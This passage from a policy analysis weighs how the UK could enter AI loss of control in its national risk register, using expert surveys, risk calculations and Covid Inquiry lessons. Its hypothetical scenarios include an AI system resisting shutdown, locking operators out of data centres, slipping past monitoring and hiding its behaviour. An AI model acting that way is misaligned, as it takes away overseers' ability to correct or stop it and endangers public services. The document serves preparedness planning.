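An expert whose view never changed could therefore still give a higher score in the third year than in the first. A danger that takes more than two years to prepare for could also get a low score because of the two-year window.

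### Other estimates from 2025 and 2026

A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about much greater harm, in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

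Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, an average 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. This was 8 percentage points lower than with no additional precautions, which implies a chance of about 17% without them. At a constant rate, 17% in five years is about 7% in two, and 9% is about 4%. The precautions would therefore leave the non-malicious score at 4 but lower the malicious score from 4 to 3.

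The highest figure, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities". This category includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures, so the figure cannot be divided between the UK's malicious and non-malicious risks.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but these use a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. They also cite a tournament in which forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century.

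| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate | UK likelihood score over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 experts for Good Ancestors | Loss of control kills more than nine people or costs over A$20 million in Australia within five years | 10–20% | 4 |
| Delphi panel, no additional precautions | Misalignment causes a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | about 17% | 4 |
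| Delphi panel, pragmatic precautions | The same | 9% | 4 |
| Tournament forecasters | A catastrophe on a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, by 2030 | 0.01–0.35% | 1 or 2 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile, because the Australian experts gave roughly the same probability to an event with ten deaths as the Delphi panel gave to one with a million. Misalignment is a broader category than loss of control, and the Delphi panel considered the whole world, which could explain some of the mismatch. But the experts may also have responded to how worrying the subject seemed and paid less attention to the exact threshold.

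The similar percentages are not independent confirmation either. Alexander Saeri contributed to the Australian study, and its lead author, Greg Sadler, is among the Delphi study's many listed authors.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. Their experts specialise in AI risks and have no track record as forecasters. Earlier research has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Some of the experts nominated themselves through a public form. Each rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and there are no past cases of catastrophic misalignment to check their answers against.

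The experts also gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. If each had exactly a 5% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 71%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The list includes risks such as AI that performs worse for some groups of people, so the high figures may partly come from the financial threshold for a catastrophe. In pilot tests the researchers raised that threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Losses like these could reach the threshold gradually, without any single emergency.

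The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". A pandemic may be that likely, but a limit on tolerable risk makes more sense for AI because a regulator could refuse to license an AI system and has no such control over a virus. That limit would be a rule for developers, however, and the people compiling a national register would still need to estimate what might happen if the rule failed.

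### Can analysts calculate the risk instead?

Analysts can also build a likelihood from smaller estimates, using the bow-tie diagrams that Norwegian defence researchers recommended for deliberate acts. On the left side of the diagram, they multiply the probability of each cause by the chance that every safeguard against it fails, then add the results for all the causes. On the right side, they multiply this total by the chance that attempts to limit the damage also fail. Some researchers have started to lay out loss of control this way.

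For a national data centre lockout, an analyst might use these invented figures for the next two years:

- 30% chance that an AI system tries to block a shutdown at a critical site
- 30% chance that the monitoring misses the attempt
- 25% chance that the operators' separate command line fails
- 30% chance that the outage then lasts a week

The product is about 0.7%, which scores 2. Suppose each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine in either direction, giving a range of 0.08% to 6%, or scores from 1 to 4. If the system waits until both the monitoring and the command line are down, the two safeguards could fail together 30% of the time. The chance of a lockout would then be 2.7%, which scores 3.

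The calculation is still useful because it shows which number matters most and what a better safeguard would achieve. But until researchers fill the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found, the calculated likelihood will mostly reflect the analyst's guesses.

Stix and colleagues avoided the problem because their three degrees of loss of control don't include likelihoods. A government can use the degrees to judge how bad a scenario would be, but not how much to spend on preventing it.

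### What a register entry could contain now

A single likelihood score would be hard to defend, because none of these estimates is for a specific national scenario. The Australian figure covers too many minor events, and the Delphi figure covers harm to the whole world.

A range would show the uncertainty better, but it would have to cover four of the register's five likelihood scores, because the estimates in the table run from 0.01% to 20%. The register can show wide uncertainty, as it does for digital resilience failure, but readers would probably remember only the dot that marks the central estimate.

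For now, the most defensible entry would have a detailed scenario and an impact score but no position on the matrix. The register already leaves a few attacks off the matrix. Officials could base the lockout's impact on the existing entry for disruption to data infrastructure, which scores 4, then adjust it for the difficulty of removing a system that resists repairs. They could also note in the entry that experts disagree about the likelihood by a factor of a thousand or more, partly because they have answered different questions.

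The main drawback is that officials could not use the entry to compare loss of control with other risks when they set budgets. They could start to fix this by asking a panel to estimate the chance that an AI system, acting on nobody's orders, locks out the operators of a UK data centre and takes public services offline nationwide for a week. The panel should include forecasters with good track records as well as AI specialists, and each member should give separate estimates for two years and five years. Officials could then score the risk over either period without assuming a constant rate. If most estimates fell within one or two columns of the matrix, officials could add the risk to it.

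## What would change if loss of control were entered in a register?

In its 2025 action plan on resilience, the UK Government commits to assigning a department to plan for each risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). As worded, the commitment does not cover chronic risks, which the government assesses separately. Whether anyone has to plan for loss of control could therefore depend on which assessment officials put it in.

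### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, blames part of the country's poor preparation on its risk assessments. Before the pandemic, these had two scenarios for infectious disease:

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
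| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Planners had scenarios for a huge influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of another disease, but none for a huge pandemic of a disease other than influenza. The Inquiry concluded that officials therefore saw no need to prepare separately for such a pandemic, and gave too little thought to the skills, technology and resources they would need. It called the omission a "fundamental error", because the SARS and MERS outbreaks had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

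The smaller scenario was based on little evidence. The government's expert committee on pathogens had called such an outbreak likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department still used the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 as its only model. Assessors could make the same mistake with loss of control if they based their scenario on the AI incidents of 2026, none of which approached national scale.

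Officials also assumed that influenza would spread largely unchecked, so they planned for mass illness and death but not for how to prevent them. They did not assess the side effects of a lockdown either. Between February and April 2020 the economy shrank by 25%, partly because of the lockdown. An AI emergency could force a similar choice. If hospitals and banks relied on a misbehaving model, switching it off would stop one kind of harm and cause another, and it would be better to assess the harm from a shutdown beforehand.

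An entry did not guarantee a plan, however. From 2008 to 2019 the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended considering a wider range of scenarios and giving less weight to likelihood, since governments should plan for unlikely events too. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies team before the pandemic, told the Inquiry that her team lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. That constraint favours adding one well-chosen AI scenario rather than ten.

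### What the government changed

In its response, the UK Government (2025) kept the reasonable worst-case scenario as the benchmark for building general capabilities, but agreed that planners should not rely on it alone. Departments must consider several variations of each risk. If two variations need significantly different planning or responses, the NSRA presents them separately. That rule seems to support a separate scenario for loss of control, because a faulty update stays fixed once engineers correct it, while an AI system that resists its operators might undo the correction.

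The Inquiry also wanted to stop lead departments from running the preparations for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect all of society. The UK government kept the lead departments, but according to its progress update of July 2025, the Cabinet Office now co-leads each of these risks. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal operational plan for each, with thresholds for taking charge and a list of the data it would need.

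A risk qualifies for this treatment if its impact score is catastrophic, and the government mentions no test of likelihood. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, but an entry that scored 5 for impact should get a central plan even if officials thought it very unlikely. An entry that scored 4, like the existing one for disruption to data infrastructure, probably would not.

The government has also started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that assesses impact alongside the country's capabilities to respond. This method would suit loss of control, because nobody would have to estimate how likely it is.

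### Five ways to enter it

Officials could leave AI as a chronic risk, add an acute accident entry, widen the cyber attack entry to cover intrusions by AI agents, add a pair of entries, or add a scenario with no likelihood score. In the table below, the time windows for malicious and non-malicious risks and the lack of scores for chronic risks are documented. The rest is inferred from how the government treats similar risks, because it has not publicly named an owner for loss of control.

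| Option | Probable owner | Window and evidence | What could be published | What local responders would prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays a chronic risk | Cabinet Office, which now has AI strategy | No window; research and workshops | Nearly everything, as now | Nothing specific |
| Acute accident entry | Department responsible for data infrastructure | Five years; models, failure records and tests of AI systems | The scenario and both scores | A long loss of digital services |
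| Wider cyber attack entry | Owners of the present cyber entries | Two years; intelligence and tests of AI systems | The scenario, perhaps with only a group score | A cyber attack, as now |
| Paired entries | One owner for each entry | Two years for the attack, five for the accident | The accident in full, the attack in part | A long outage whose cause may be unknown |
| Scenario with no likelihood | Cabinet Office | No window; engineering analysis and exercises | The scenario and its impact score | A long outage in which repairs may not last |

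Keeping AI as a chronic risk takes the fewest resources, and it suits the slow form of loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising. Officials could improve this option by linking the AI entry to the risk of accidental disruption to data infrastructure. The owner of that risk would then have to consider AI as a cause, but nobody would have to plan for a sudden lockout.

An accident entry would create that duty, and the government could publish most of the entry. But an owner who is used to equipment faults might assume too readily that repairs will last. The owner would also have to estimate the likelihood of loss of control over five years, which would mean guessing how models that nobody has built yet will behave.

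Widening the cyber attack entry would probably be quickest. It fits the first hours of an incident, when victims are likely to mistake an AI agent for a human attacker, as Hugging Face did. But the entry might not move on the matrix, because the likelihood bands are wide and a small extra risk from AI agents could leave it in the same band. The wording could also fail to cover an AI system that locks its own operators out of a data centre, because that system has not intruded from outside. British assessors would have to change what they count as well as the entry's title. American officials renamed their "cyber attack against data" entry without changing what they counted.

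Paired entries would follow the pattern the register already uses for water and data infrastructure. One would cover a person who orders an AI system to resist shutdown, and the other a misaligned system that resists shutdown without being told to. Early in an emergency, officials might not know which had happened, and each entry's owner could leave the work to the other. Officials would need to name a leader for that period. They would still need a way to estimate the likelihood of the misaligned case, which neither existing method provides.

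A scenario with no likelihood avoids that problem and is closest to the Inquiry's advice. Officials would still need a way to tell whether the danger was growing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels based on observed signs of loss of control. At level 0, nobody has seen any. At level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, there have been isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same sign.

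In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at warning level 2. A risk owner could attach an action to each level, such as checking at level 2 that operators of critical data centres have a command line no AI system can reach. However, the levels measure how much evidence has accumulated, not how likely a disaster is. If a system hid its behaviour well, the warning level could stay low until the emergency began.

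The choice between the five options would make less difference to local responders than to central government. Most emergencies in the UK are local matters, according to the UK Government's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2023). The Cabinet Office reports that officials have recently assessed how ready England's local resilience forums are for cyber incidents and for disruption to telecoms, water, gas and electricity. Much of the preparation they would need to do for an AI entry is therefore familiar. For example, a council could print a weekly list of residents who depend on home care, which would help in any outage.

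A council could not isolate an AI system in a private company's data centre. It would need a new entry to include a realistic estimate of how long services might be down, and a warning not to abandon its paper records as soon as services came back.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics as emergencies that call for mass monitoring and prevention. The paper's description of the plan gives no likelihoods, and it is unclear whether the Chinese government had loss of control in mind.

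### Proposals for an AI emergency

The UK government commissioned the most detailed public study of how to respond to loss of control, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote for RAND Europe. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found no agreement on which abilities could lead to this or which warning signs to look for, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

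Somani and colleagues consider ordinary cyber security, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient. Containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They therefore put much of their effort into earlier warning:

- Governments should agree a definition with developers, track large computing resources, and consider making developers report incidents.
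- Governments should also protect employees of AI companies who raise concerns.
- Developers should decide in advance when to escalate an incident, rehearse doing so, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

Most of these steps would be useful wherever the register placed the risk. The missing threshold matters most for an acute entry with a catastrophic impact score, because the Cabinet Office's operational plans have to specify when it takes charge. Others have started to draft such thresholds. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria, applied in sequence, for deciding when to involve other countries, and reports on trying them against real incidents. A government would need its own criteria for an emergency at home.

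A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concentrated on legal powers. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises its recommendations. The think tank argues that the government cannot intervene properly in an AI crisis and depends on "imperfect and fragile" voluntary commitments from companies. It wants an AI bill that would require companies to report serious incidents. In a crisis, the bill would also let ministers demand information from the companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The think tank also recommends a national AI security strategy and regular tests of the country's readiness, with leading AI companies taking part.

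These powers would matter most if a company was slow to accept responsibility. The owner of a locked data centre would probably welcome help, but the developer of the model might doubt that its product was the cause and refuse to withdraw it from other customers. A register entry could show ministers in advance that their plan depended on a power they did not have, although it could not compel the developer to act.

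None of the proposals the House of Lords Library collected for the January 2026 debate would amend the National Risk Register. The proposals include international "off switches" for AI systems that escape control, and making cloud companies liable for escaped systems that run on their hardware. The closest thing to such an amendment proposal is a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the register's next edition would include loss of control.

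### The review of the Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 sets out the duties of local responders and allows ministers to make emergency regulations. The government is reviewing the Act and has asked the public for views. The review is due to report in March 2027. In describing the review, the Cabinet Office mentions a possible formal role for mayors but does not mention AI. Respondents could still raise AI, and the government plans to look for specific changes to the law.

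The Act may already apply to a severe loss of control. Its definition of an emergency includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting communications, health services, or supplies of water, energy or money. A week-long national lockout could meet that test whatever its cause. It would not meet the Act's separate test for damage to national security, which requires war or terrorism.

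The emergency powers are less certain to help. Regulations under the Act can prohibit activities, but only when the need is urgent and existing law is not enough, and they would have little force against a developer abroad. Ministers did not use these powers during Covid-19. The Act also requires utilities and telephone companies to cooperate with emergency responders and share information, but does not list AI developers among them. The review could consider adding them, which would be a modest change.

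Plans work better if the legal powers exist beforehand. The War Book of 1939 contained the government's instructions for moving the country to a war footing. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that officials could not have designed it or carried it out without existing emergency powers and earlier War Books going back to 1911.

### Objections to an entry

Thin evidence would be a good reason not to publish a likelihood, but a weaker reason to have no scenario. The assessments of 2014 and 2016 left out risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years. Even the lowest forecast in the previous section, a 0.01% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030, is twice that cut-off. The forecast was not specific to the UK, and it is unclear whether the present assessment has a similar cut-off. But the earlier rule shows that officials have not required a risk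 to be likely before including it.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an American study with loss of control as one of its three scenarios, points out that planners in counterterrorism and public health already prepare for threats whose nature and timing they cannot predict. Governments can also rehearse an AI emergency without knowing its probability. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to develop the exercises, so the UK government has some of the expertise to run its own.

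Adding a scenario based on thin evidence still has drawbacks. Each scenario takes time from experts who could be working on floods or pandemics, and a badly chosen one can mislead planners for years, as the SARS scenario did. Officials would need to label the AI scenario as provisional and revise it as test results changed.

Another objection is that the worst cases of loss of control are not "reasonable" worst cases, since no emergency plan would help after human extinction. But the register excludes the most extreme versions of other risks too, and its pandemic scenario is far from the worst disease imaginable. Officials could use what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, in which the damage is great but people can still contain it. For cases in which regaining control is impossible, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends investing now to limit what an AI system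 could attack. Regulators and engineers would still have to do that work if the register covered only a milder event. Ministers might even assume that the entry covered the extreme cases too, much as officials before Covid-19 let one influenza scenario represent every pandemic.

The government already has an AI risk register that includes loss of control, and keeping the details there makes sense because the people who maintain it know the subject. But the promise to plan for every risk applies to the NSRA, and no similar promise for the AI register is public. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone has written a plan for loss of control, and the missing SARS plan gives them a reason to want that check.

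The AI register and the NSRA can coexist. The UK Health Security Agency has its own assessment of health risks, which uses an adapted version of the NSRA's method and covers more hazards in more detail. The AI register could work the same way, with one of its scenarios included in the NSRA and the rest kept only in the AI register.

The last worry, which has some basis, is that treating loss of control as a security matter would narrow attention to hostile actors. Of the acute risks, the government's chronic risks analysis links AI only to attacks, and TIME's account of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's report gives two examples of an AI disaster, one of which is a terrorist attack. A risk owner from the security services might also keep more of the scenario secret, although data centre operators would need to read it.

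But "security" can also cover risks that no enemy causes. The government's biological security strategy covers biological risks however they arise, including natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience used the UK's approach to biological security as its model. The AI Security Institute has kept working on loss of control since the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025. Chinese uses the same word for safety and security. Officials could reduce the risk of a misleading label by naming the entry after the event, for example "AI system that its operators cannot stop". Responders would then know what they were facing without deciding whether anyone intended it.
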